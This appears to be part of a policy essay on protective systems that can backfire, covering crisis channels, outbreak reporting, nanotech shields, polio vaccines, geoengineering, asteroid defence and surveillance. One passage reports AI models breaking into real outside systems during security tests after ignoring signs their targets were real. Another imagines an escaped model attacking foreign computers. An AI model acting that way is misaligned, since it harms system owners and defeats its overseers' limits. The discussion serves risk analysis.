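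Even when governments have a working line to each other, one side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China has tended to treat such contacts as a reward for good relations, while American officials see them as most useful when relations are bad.

Recipients also need to know who sent a message. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check, so it exposes a forged or altered message. It can't show that the contents are true, and the false Hawaii alert came from the proper agency through the proper system. Corrections need signatures too, or an attacker could cancel a genuine warning.

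If governments share raw data, the recipient can check a claim without relying on the sender's judgment. In 1998 Russia and the United States agreed to share warning data, and in 2000 they signed a plan for a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would work side by side. A Russian officer there could have asked an American colleague about an unexplained rocket within a minute. Disputes followed over matters such as taxes and legal liability, and the centre never opened. Sharing data also reveals what a country's sensors can and can't see, so governments may withhold some of it, possibly the part an anxious rival most wants.

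Joint exercises would reveal practical problems, such as an unstaffed desk or a word that translates badly. They should include false alarms, so that both sides practise withdrawing a warning as well as sending one. But a government can mistake another's exercise for preparations for an attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack.

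### Reporting outbreaks

Disease outbreaks already have a worldwide notification system. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event. It must notify WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it could seriously harm public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new kinds of human influenza. WHO can also ask a government to verify news reports and other unofficial sources, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours.

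If infections double every five days, they would grow by about 50% in the three days that these rules allow. The longest delays have come before the 48 hours begin or after WHO has the information. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014, and WHO did not declare an international emergency until August.

Governments have also withheld information. SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The current reporting rules, which date from 2005, were partly a response to that delay. In December 2019 WHO first learned of the Wuhan cases from public reports rather than a formal notification. It asked China for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January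 that the virus was spreading between people.

A country can lose money by reporting an outbreak promptly. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government may therefore wait for more evidence before reporting the next outbreak. Compensation for such losses could encourage prompt reporting, as could an agreement not to impose travel bans automatically.

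Sewage sequencing will make decisions about notifying WHO harder. The unfamiliar influenza-like virus in the Center for Health Security's scenario would be unusual and might spread abroad, so the government should probably notify WHO before it has found a patient. The government would then have to admit that the signal might be laboratory contamination. A notice that states how certain the evidence is, includes the genetic sequence and gives a time for the next update would let other countries prepare without closing their borders.

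### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a similar arrangement for AI. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments published nearly the same text. The White House version had "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version had "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel.

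China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

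The published text of the AI agreement does not define an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis.

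If a research model escaped its controls in the United States and broke into Chinese computers, Chinese defenders would see an attack from American machines and might reasonably suspect the American government. A message sent within the first hour could give the time of the escape, the addresses the model was using and whether the company that built it had stopped it. China could check some of this against its own records. A message without technical evidence might look like a cover story. But the company might hesitate to report the escape for fear of lawsuits or of revealing how its model works, much as governments hesitate to report outbreaks.

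The statements on military AI from November 2026 are less firm. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans would always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation" would start without a human. The first would seem to rule out the automatic guns that already defend many ships, while the second might allow them.

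China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records only that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His remark is about AI in general, and the account mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

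The difference could matter for Golden Dome, whose space-based interceptors may have to fire without a human decision. American officials could argue that firing one is not a major military operation, or that a person was involved because someone had switched the system on. Chinese officials could see the system as breaking Trump's promise.

The two governments have had this sort of problem before. In May 2026 both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term. Such vagueness can help leaders reach an agreement at a summit, but a short written list of permitted and forbidden actions would be more useful to officers who have minutes to decide whether the other side has broken the agreement.

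## Protective measures that do damage themselves

A protective system can be dangerous even if every government understands and trusts it, because its protective action may harm the people or environment it protects. Writers on nanotechnology argued about this in 2000, but as of 2026 nobody can build the machines they had in mind. Some vaccines raise a similar problem and have a long record of use.

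### The quarrel over active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler defined an active shield as an automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". He thought such shields could stop dangerous replicators (machines that copy themselves), partly because defenders, like an immune system, have prepared positions and stockpiles. He also thought the leading developers could use automated engineering to put the equivalent of a million years' work into the shield.

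Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, replied that nothing could stop the shield from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, and he had concluded from years of trying to make software reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

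Joy didn't explain how the shield would go wrong, but the failure would probably start with the defender mistaking harmless things for threats, because harmless things are far more common. According to Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, a cubic metre of air in a congested city contains about 150 million dust particles, and a cubic metre of seawater contains about 30 trillion viruses. If that cubic metre of air also contained five replicators, roughly the density at which Freitas thought improved monitors might detect them, there would be 30 million dust particles for each replicator. A defender that misjudged one dust particle in a million would make 30 mistakes for every replicator it correctly identified.

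Destroying 30 specks of dust does no harm, and wrongly destroying living things may not matter either if the errors are scattered. Freitas imagined 10^21 monitoring machines that would visit every cell on Earth, except bacteria, about once a year. If they wrongly destroyed one cell in a trillion, the loss would be about 2.5 tonnes of living matter a year, spread over the whole planet. Errors that always hit the same target are much worse. If every machine misidentified maize pollen as a replicator, the maize harvest could fail even if the error rate across all cells was tiny.

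Replication makes this worse because a faulty defender passes its fault on to its copies. At 100 seconds per copy, about the fastest rate Freitas thought plausible, one faulty machine could become 10^21 in 70 doublings, or just under two hours. Waste heat and shortages of materials would slow replication. Freitas calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by only about 4°C, and faster ones would be easier to detect by their heat.

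Drexler proposed that replicators compare several copies of their own instructions, which would make mutations extremely rare. But that wouldn't protect against a mistake in the original instructions, because the machines would copy it perfectly.

### Defenders that cannot copy themselves

Freitas proposed building defenders in advance that could not replicate. One threat he considered was a cloud of airborne replicators that blocks sunlight. He suggested countering it by launching 88 kilograms of tiny machines from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. Together the machines would carry a net of carbon fibres large enough to cover the Earth and fine enough to catch the replicators, and they could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day.

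This answers much of Joy's objection, since a defence that can't replicate can't grow out of control. It doesn't solve the identification problem, because a mesh alone can't tell a replicator from a bacterium of the same size. Freitas also noted that designers would need special procedures for birds and insects. If a false alarm triggered the launch, a million sites would still sweep the sky with nets unnecessarily.

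Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Joy as calling such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. They reply that a ban on research would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that might otherwise develop defences. That is a good reason to study defences, but it does not show that any particular one would be safe to deploy.

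### Kurzweil's immune system

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that a shield might attack what it protects. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006), he argued that nobody would choose to live without an immune system just because it can cause autoimmune disease. He agreed with Freitas that defenders that could not replicate would be enough at first, but he expected threats to become so varied later that defenders would have to replicate quickly on the spot. In one attack he described, replicators spread for weeks at a density too low for easy detection, then each multiplies a thousand trillionfold in about 90 minutes. Defenders from a distant depot might arrive too late.

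Kurzweil is right that a dangerous defence may still be worth having, because it may remove more risk than it adds. But the human immune system is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable in a planetary shield. There are more than eight billion human immune systems, and when one kills the person it protects, everyone else survives. Evolution also had hundreds of millions of years to eliminate bad designs, through the deaths of the animals that had them. A planetary shield would have only one planet to protect and no history of trial and error.

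Kurzweil also pointed out that antivirus software had kept computer viruses down to a nuisance. Faulty security updates have since caused worldwide damage, but ordinary antivirus software doesn't spread by itself. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a program that did. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful program called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. Its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic and disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, among other services. This replicating defender did damage even though it mostly identified its target correctly.

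Despite their disagreement, Freitas and Kurzweil both supported restricting machines that forage and copy themselves in the open. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium, while Kurzweil supported a similar rule from the Foresight Institute, with exceptions for space probes and for the shield itself. The shield needs its exception only if Freitas's prepared stocks would not be enough. In that case, the argument for a replicating shield depends on error rates that nobody can estimate for machines that don't exist.

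### The oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in a child's gut and produces strong immunity there. The child then sheds the virus for weeks. Where sanitation is poor, the virus reaches other children and immunises some of them, which doctors long counted as an advantage. But as the virus copies itself, it can regain the ability to cause polio.

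The type 2 polio vaccine virus is weakened largely by two mutations, and changing one letter of its genetic code can undo one of them. Poliovirus miscopies roughly one letter in 10,000, and each letter can change to any of three others, so a particular change appears about once in 30,000 copies. If a child's gut produces 300 million copies, that change will appear about 10,000 times. Viruses with it multiply better, so they soon outnumber the others.

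In a well-vaccinated community, the altered virus finds few people to infect and dies out. Where many children lack immunity, it can spread for months and mutate further until it causes paralysis as wild polio does. Health agencies call it circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus when they find genetically linked viruses in at least two sources at least two months apart, according to the outbreak notice *Circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1- Israel*.

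The last natural case of wild type 2 polio occurred in 1999. The type 2 part of the oral vaccine was still causing outbreaks, so in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to a version without it, within about two weeks. They had to act together because a country that kept the old vaccine could have exported the type 2 vaccine virus to places where newborns no longer received type 2 protection. The plan also called for at least one dose of an injected vaccine made from killed virus. That vaccine prevents paralysis but does much less than the oral vaccine to stop the virus from multiplying in the gut, and many countries couldn't get enough of it.

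Planners expected a few outbreaks after the switch and kept a stock of type 2 oral vaccine to stop them. But type 2 vaccine viruses were still circulating in some places, and the number of children without gut immunity grew every month. The emergency vaccine contained the same virus that had caused the outbreaks, and campaigns that missed too many children started new ones. Type 2 vaccine-derived cases rose from two in 2016 to more than 1,000 in 2020. An independent evaluation, which the polio programme commissioned and published in 2024, called the switch "an unqualified failure". According to the evaluation, the outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children, and responding to them cost over $1.3 billion.

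The table's vaccine-derived cases come from WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) of 29 July, and its wild cases come from the 12 August update.

| Year | Type 2 vaccine-derived paralysis cases | Wild polio cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 396 | 12 |
| 2024 | 448 | 99 |
| 2025 | 227 | 52 |
| 2026, to late July or mid-August | 65 | 18 |

The fall since 2024 may not last. *Polio This Week* (2026), from GPEI, the partnership that runs the eradication programme, reports 55 type 2 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 23 September, up from seven in all of 2025. Wild polio has also increased. By early November there had been 50 cases in Afghanistan and nine in Pakistan, according to Herriman (2026), in *Polio*. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping the type 2 outbreaks.

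Wild polio is rare only because people vaccinate against it, so the table does not mean that the vaccine does more harm than good. In 1988, wild polio paralysed about 350,000 people. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026). At that rate, Pakistan would have had as many cases in two months as the 3,300 in the evaluation.

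When a threat becomes rare, a measure that protects less well but adds less risk may become the better choice. In the United States, the oral polio vaccine caused 154 cases of paralysis between 1980 and 1999, while imported wild virus caused six. The country switched entirely to the killed vaccine in 2000.

Researchers have since redesigned the type 2 oral vaccine, and countries began using the new version in March 2021. They rebuilt the part of the virus that had reverted most easily, so that no single change restores its strength. If two particular changes must occur in the same copy, the chance is about one in 900 million per copy, so a gut that makes 300 million copies would produce such a virus in only about one in three infections. The virus can also change in other ways, such as by exchanging genes with related viruses. Early estimates suggested that the new vaccine was about 80% less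 likely to start outbreaks than the old one, but it has started some, and the programme first reported them in 2023.

Engineers could probably make replicating defenders copy themselves far more accurately than a virus does, so polio is a less useful guide to the danger of copying errors. But engineers would still have to predict how the machines behave in places with poor coverage and slow responses, which is where the 2016 plan failed.

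### Vaccines designed to spread

The oral polio vaccine spread as a side effect, but some researchers want to design vaccines to spread, mainly to immunize wild animals that carry human diseases. For Lassa virus, for example, they would insert one of its genes into a milder virus that already spreads among the rats that carry Lassa. Nobody can inject most of the wild rats in West Africa, but a vaccine that spread among them might stop the disease before it reached people.

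Around 2000, Spanish researchers tested a self-spreading vaccine against two rabbit diseases on a small island with about 300 rabbits. They vaccinated about a quarter of the rabbits, and within about a month roughly half of the unvaccinated ones they tested had antibodies.

Supporters often propose a vaccine that spreads too weakly to sustain itself. If each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to R others on average, and R is below one, the vaccine dies out. One direct dose then reaches, on average,

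1 / (1 − R)

animals in total. That is two animals if R is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and ten if it is 0.9. But the benefit comes from moving closer to the point where the vaccine no longer dies out. At 0.5, a mutation would have to double transmission to reach that point, while at 0.9 an increase of about 11% is enough.

More transmission also gives such mutations more chances to appear. If R is 0.8, 10,000 direct doses lead to about 40,000 transmissions. If one transmission in 100,000 produces a mutation that raises R above one, the chance of at least one such mutation is about 33%. If R were 0.5, there would be only 10,000 transmissions, and the chance would be about 10%, even if the larger change needed to raise R above one were equally common.

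Supporters reply that the most likely mutation is the loss of the inserted gene, which would leave a mild virus that the animals already carry. That is plausible for some designs, but rarer changes remain possible. Filippa Lentzos and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2022 that nobody could reliably control such a virus after release, and that it could cross borders without neighbouring countries' consent. The research could also help people make a more transmissible weapon. In humans, a spreading vaccine would also reach people who had not consented to it.

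A less risky method is to put a vaccine gel on the fur of captured bats, so that other bats swallow it while grooming them. This reaches several animals for each one researchers catch, and the gel runs out because it doesn't replicate. It can't spread through a whole region by itself, but it may be the better choice for many diseases.

### Security tests that reached real computers

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, so that they know which safeguards the models need. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during such tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because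 the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; *The Indian Express*, September 2026).

The instruction about the simulation made sense only while the network was sealed. Once the network was open, it gave the models a reason to ignore signs that they were doing harm, so their caution was a weak backup for the network barrier. One stronger limit is separate network equipment that passes traffic only to listed test machines and raises an alarm if anything else responds. This works whether or not a model treats its targets as simulated. Testers can also tell a model to stop whenever it finds evidence of a real system, but then a very realistic simulation may stop the test.

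These models were not defending anything, so the comparison with a working protective system is limited. But a future protective system might send AI agents into computer networks to stop an escaped AI. Those agents would need much the same skills as these models, and permission to use them on real computers.

### What the limits cost

Leaving out replication means that a defence must have enough strength ready in advance, or be able to manufacture more in time. Freitas estimated that defenders can keep a population of replicators from growing if

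mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy one replicator / time for a replicator to copy itself) × mass of replicators

If a defender can destroy a replicator in 10 seconds and a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need 1% of the replicators' mass. If the alarm comes ten doublings late, or just under three hours, they need about 1,000 times as much mass. Factories could produce more defenders and would be easier to shut down than machines loose in the environment, but making and delivering the new defenders would take time. The killed polio vaccine has a similar disadvantage, because health workers have to reach every child with a needle.

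A built-in expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it helps only if it comes before most of the damage. Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but it disrupted networks within days of its release. A measure that expires quickly must also be renewed often, and an attacker may wait for a renewal to fail.

Expiry is also less reliable in machines that copy themselves. Suppose each machine has a counter meant to stop its descendants after 20 doublings, when there are about a million of them, and the counter fails in one copy in a billion. A single released machine then has about a 0.1% chance of producing a descendant that keeps copying past the limit. If operators release 1,000 machines, the chance of at least one such descendant is about 65%.

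An external limit on copying avoids some of this problem. In Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil recommended the "broadcast architecture", in which machines must get their copying instructions from a secure central server. He later acknowledged that someone could modify the design so that machines keep the instructions and pass them on. The architecture therefore protects better against accidents than against sabotage. A defence built this way also could not grow if it lost contact with the server.

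Limiting a defence's range limits how much of the world a mistake can affect. An island can contain a rabbit vaccine fairly well, but a defence confined to one country can't remove airborne replicators that drift in from the next. Designers can also limit what triggers a defence. Drexler suggested a space-based shield that would fire only at massive flights of missiles. Its owners couldn't use it to attack a few satellites, but it would also let a single missile through.

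Some defences can capture a suspected threat instead of destroying it. Freitas's machines could enclose particles in their nets, which in theory could hold about 28 times the number of replicators needed to block the sunlight. Operators could then release harmless particles caught by mistake, but the dangerous ones would stay intact and could escape through a torn net. Other protective actions cannot be undone. For example, nobody can recall a live vaccine virus once it has spread widely.

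Small trials, like small first stages of a software rollout, can miss rare problems. If a vaccine harms none of 300 rabbits, it could still harm up to about 1% of rabbits, by the rule of three. Some plans cannot be tested in a representative small trial. One country could not have tested the 2016 vaccine switch by itself, because its neighbours' vaccine would have kept reintroducing the virus.

Trials also take time. The redesigned polio vaccine was first tested in humans in 2017, on volunteers living in a sealed container village in Antwerp, and wider use began in 2021. From 2017 to 2020, vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus paralysed more than 1,500 people, though a faster programme could have prevented only some of those cases.

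## Losing a system the world relies on, or losing control of it

Vaccines and interceptors can do harm when somebody uses them. Other protective systems do the most harm when they stop working after people have come to rely on them, or when the wrong people gain control of them.

### The levee effect

While a protective system works, people take more risks and let other defences lapse. If the system then fails, the damage can be worse than if nobody had built it. The term d in the inequality for comparing risks represents this effect.

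The best measurements come from levees, the embankments that keep rivers off low land. Since the 1940s geographers have argued that levees encourage people to build behind them, a pattern called the levee effect. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that the growth of American towns onto floodplains sped up by 62% after levees were built, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties.

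Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses every ten years, an average of 100 a year. A levee that fails once a century cuts the average to ten. But if people feel safe and build until there are 10,000 houses, the average returns to 100 a year, and the losses come in a single disaster ten times as large as any before. The extra houses have some value, so the levee may still be worth having, but it no longer reduces average flood damage.

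Planners sometimes count on flood defences to bring new development. Raymond Burby wrote in 2006 that when the US Army Corps of Engineers justified new levees around New Orleans in the 1960s, 79% of the expected benefit came from development the levees would make possible. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the defences failed and water covered about 80% of the city.

### Termination shock

Some scientists propose cooling the planet by spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets (aerosols) that reflect sunlight. The aerosols would mask warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, call the masked warming "ecological debt". By their formula, a carbon dioxide concentration of 800 parts per million, nearly twice today's 427, would warm the world about 3.5°C above preindustrial temperatures.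 If aerosols held warming at 1.5°C, they would be masking 2°C. Climate models suggest this would take about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly what the volcano Pinatubo released in 1991.

If the spraying stopped, the droplets would fall out of the stratosphere but the carbon dioxide would remain for centuries. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that 92% of the aerosol would still be there after a month and half after about eight months. The oceans and land also take time to warm, so about a quarter of the eventual warming would come within a year of losing the aerosols' cooling, and half within a decade. If the aerosols had been masking 2°C of warming, temperatures would rise by roughly an extra 1°C in ten years.

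Estimates of how fast the planet would warm if solar geoengineering stopped vary with the model and the amount of warming being masked. McCusker (2014) cites studies in which the rate reaches 1°C per decade or more, and notes that even a few tenths of a degree per decade would strain people and ecosystems. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) puts the rate at about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time.

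The world would end up no hotter than if nobody had sprayed anything, but it would have much less time to adjust. A farming region can change its crops over several decades. If the climate shifts every few years, farmers may not know what to plant, and even if they do, they may not have the right seed. People would also have built cities and farms for a climate that existed only while the system worked, just as people build on land that a levee keeps dry.

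### Why a lasting stop may be unlikely

Parker and Irvine point out that a termination shock can occur only if the masked warming is large and spraying stops suddenly and does not resume for many months. They suggest that a deployment masking less than about 0.4°C could stop at any time without causing one. With a larger deployment, the aerosol is lost slowly, so operators have several months to resume spraying. Marine clouds brightened with sea salt would lose their extra reflectivity within days, so operators using that method would have only weeks to resume.

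The most useful safeguard is therefore spare capacity. Large-scale cooling would need hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so a physical attack could hardly destroy them all, though a cyberattack might ground them. If another country kept its own aircraft ready, it could take over before temperatures rose much. Money would rarely be the obstacle. Parker and Irvine calculate that China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still pay for the spraying with under 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War shrank Europe's economy by 21%.

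This is a good argument that the world could prevent a lasting stop, but somebody would have to pay for idle aircraft for decades. Parker and Irvine themselves mention New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the danger was known but the precautions were inadequate. A backup fleet that used the same flight software or sulphur supplier as the first fleet could also fail with it.

If many countries can spray aerosols, no country can end the programme alone. That makes a sudden stop less likely, but it might also leave people whose rains the aerosols had disrupted unable to stop the spraying.

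A planned phase-out would avoid the shock. To keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade, operators would need 50 years for each degree of warming masked, or a century for 2°C. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) models a five-year phase-out and classes it as rapid. A century is a long time to keep any international programme running. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would shorten the phase-out, but Hartzmark and Shue find that even a breakthrough in carbon removal might not allow a safe exit, because cheap removal lowers the price of emitting, which encourages new emissions.

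In their economic model, dependence also starts before anyone sprays. The expectation of future cooling lowers today's best carbon tax by about 3.4%. Once spraying starts, it holds back research on carbon removal until the concentration reaches 706 parts per million. The model assumes a 0.5% chance each year that the programme stops for good, or 39% over a century. People are still better off on average with the aerosols, partly because the cooling reduces damage for decades while the warming that would return if it stopped is small. This result can reverse if stops are much more likely and do serious harm even at moderate concentrations.

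That conclusion depends on how bad a stop could be. In the model, a stop at 800 parts per million permanently cuts productivity by 12.5%, on top of the damage from the returning heat. That would be a very deep depression, but civilisation would survive it.

### A double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues agree that people would have strong reasons to keep spraying, but they consider how a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy the ability to continue. The warming would then hit survivors who were already struggling.

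In Baum and colleagues' scenario, a pandemic kills much of humanity and ends trade between regions. As fuel and fertiliser run out, the survivors farm by hand, as people did for most of history, but they must do so while the temperature rises by several degrees in a decade. A few days of extreme heat while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest, and the scientists who could have predicted the next season's weather are gone. If the collapse followed a nuclear war instead, smoke from burning cities would first cool the planet, which would then warm as the smoke and the aerosols cleared. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, though they call their account exploratory and say almost nothing is known about how a collapsed society would cope.

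The added risk depends on how often such a collapse happens and how much worse the warming makes it. Suppose a collapse has a 0.1% chance each year, and losing the aerosols doubles the chance that civilisation never recovers, from 10% to 20%. The aerosols then add 0.01% a year to the risk of permanent collapse. They would be worth that risk only if unmasked warming would itself cause permanent collapse more often than once in 10,000 years, and nobody knows whether it would.

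Backup aircraft help little here, because the same catastrophe would ground them. A single country running the programme could easily lose the will or the money to continue, but it would probably not have masked much warming by then. A broad coalition could continue through almost anything, so it could be masking a great deal of warming by the time a catastrophe big enough to stop it occurred. Masking less warming limits the damage in both cases.

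### Too many necessary parts

Aerosols would be one more thing that civilisation could not do without, and Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that the length of this list is itself dangerous. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

A system with ten parts that each fail 1% of the time fails 9.6% of the time. With 50 such parts, it fails 39% of the time.

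Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from a neighbour if one of these was missing. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, special chips and a distant server that controls when the maize is watered. If the server fails, every farm that uses it has the same problem on the same day, and the paper records it replaced are gone. Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing this way, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will eventually become almost certain.

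The formula exaggerates the danger wherever one part can replace another. If each of the 50 parts had an independent spare that also failed 1% of the time, the system would fail only 0.5% of the time. Modern trade provides many such spares. For example, a region with a bad harvest can now buy food from another continent. Manheim accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness over efficiency, if resources became so abundant that spares cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find weaknesses in advance. Computer networks are already robust, but Manheim argues that their designers planned for expected faults, and an unexpected one may still bring them down.

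A protective system adds to the world's dependencies, because people come to rely on it and it relies on electricity, chips and communications. A pathogen-monitoring network that relied on one cloud provider could stop detecting outbreaks in the same outage that kept hospitals from reporting their patients.

### Steering asteroids

A protective system may also keep working after someone else takes control of it. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, examined this risk for asteroid defence. They thought steering an asteroid into Earth would be harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude, and calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one known asteroid into Earth in 2070.

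Even the search for dangerous asteroids would make them easier to misuse. Of the 100 or so large ones known in 1994, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to redirect. If astronomers found all 2,000 that probably existed, one would pass that close about every five years.

Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the 21st century at about one in 5,000, or one in 500,000 a year. If a tyrant or a fanatic were even slightly likelier than that to misuse a standing defence, the danger would outweigh the benefit. They supported searching for threatening objects but wanted to delay the deflection technology until someone found a real threat, since the warning would probably be decades long. Their advice doesn't cover comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning, but they thought a defence against those was still beyond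 reach.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* adds to the earlier geometric argument that missing Earth is much easier than hitting it. An asteroid is a poor weapon because it works once, arrives months or years after the decision to use it and may devastate the attacker's own country. Anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately has cheaper options, such as engineered diseases. The risk could grow if people settled other planets, since a colony on Mars would suffer much less from an impact on Earth.

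These replies make deliberate misuse look unlikely this century. But they rely partly on others being able to push the asteroid away again, which requires that others have the technology too. The world is therefore probably less safe if only one country can steer asteroids than if none can or several rivals can. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro thought it "wildly unrealistic" to expect rivals to balance one another or the United Nations to control access. Founders Pledge suggests leaving deflection to international consortia. In 2022, NASA showed that the basic technique works by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit.

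### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described the protective system with the greatest potential for misuse. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, humanity will probably draw it and be devastated, because police can't reliably stop individuals, no world authority can reliably stop states, and a few people among billions will want destruction.

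The policing would have to be so thorough because the population is so large. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, that is about 80 people worldwide. If police had a 99% chance of stopping each of them, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. To get that below 1%, police would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that constantly transmits video and sound. AI checks the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and officers respond within minutes. A cruder alternative would be to lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of attempting mass murder. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 prisoners would be harmless. Detectors of rare attacks have the same base-rate problem.

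Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. Critics often describe this as a recommendation, but the claim is narrower, since there may be stronger reasons against both. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

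The main objection is that the system could make a tyranny permanent. Past tyrannies fell to foreign armies, uprisings or quarrels among their leaders. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and total surveillance could expose a conspiracy at its first meeting. If such a government had a 0.1% chance each year of falling to a ruler whom nobody could ever remove, the chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that a government able to prevent catastrophes would not necessarily want to. Its rulers might develop black-ball weapons to keep power, and suppress inventions that could have protected people from them.

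Oppression could also produce more of the people whom the surveillance is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but such an effect could cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance raised the share of attackers whom police stop from 95% to 99% but also made would-be attackers five times as common, just as many would get through. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could restrict the few dangerous ones instead of watching everyone.

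### Guardians and switches for AI

Goertzel's 2012 "AI Nanny" proposal would give much of this work to an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, which would watch the world and hold back dangerous technologies. The AI would be strongly disinclined to increase its own intelligence quickly, and after a set period, perhaps 200 years, it would have to hand over control to something wiser.

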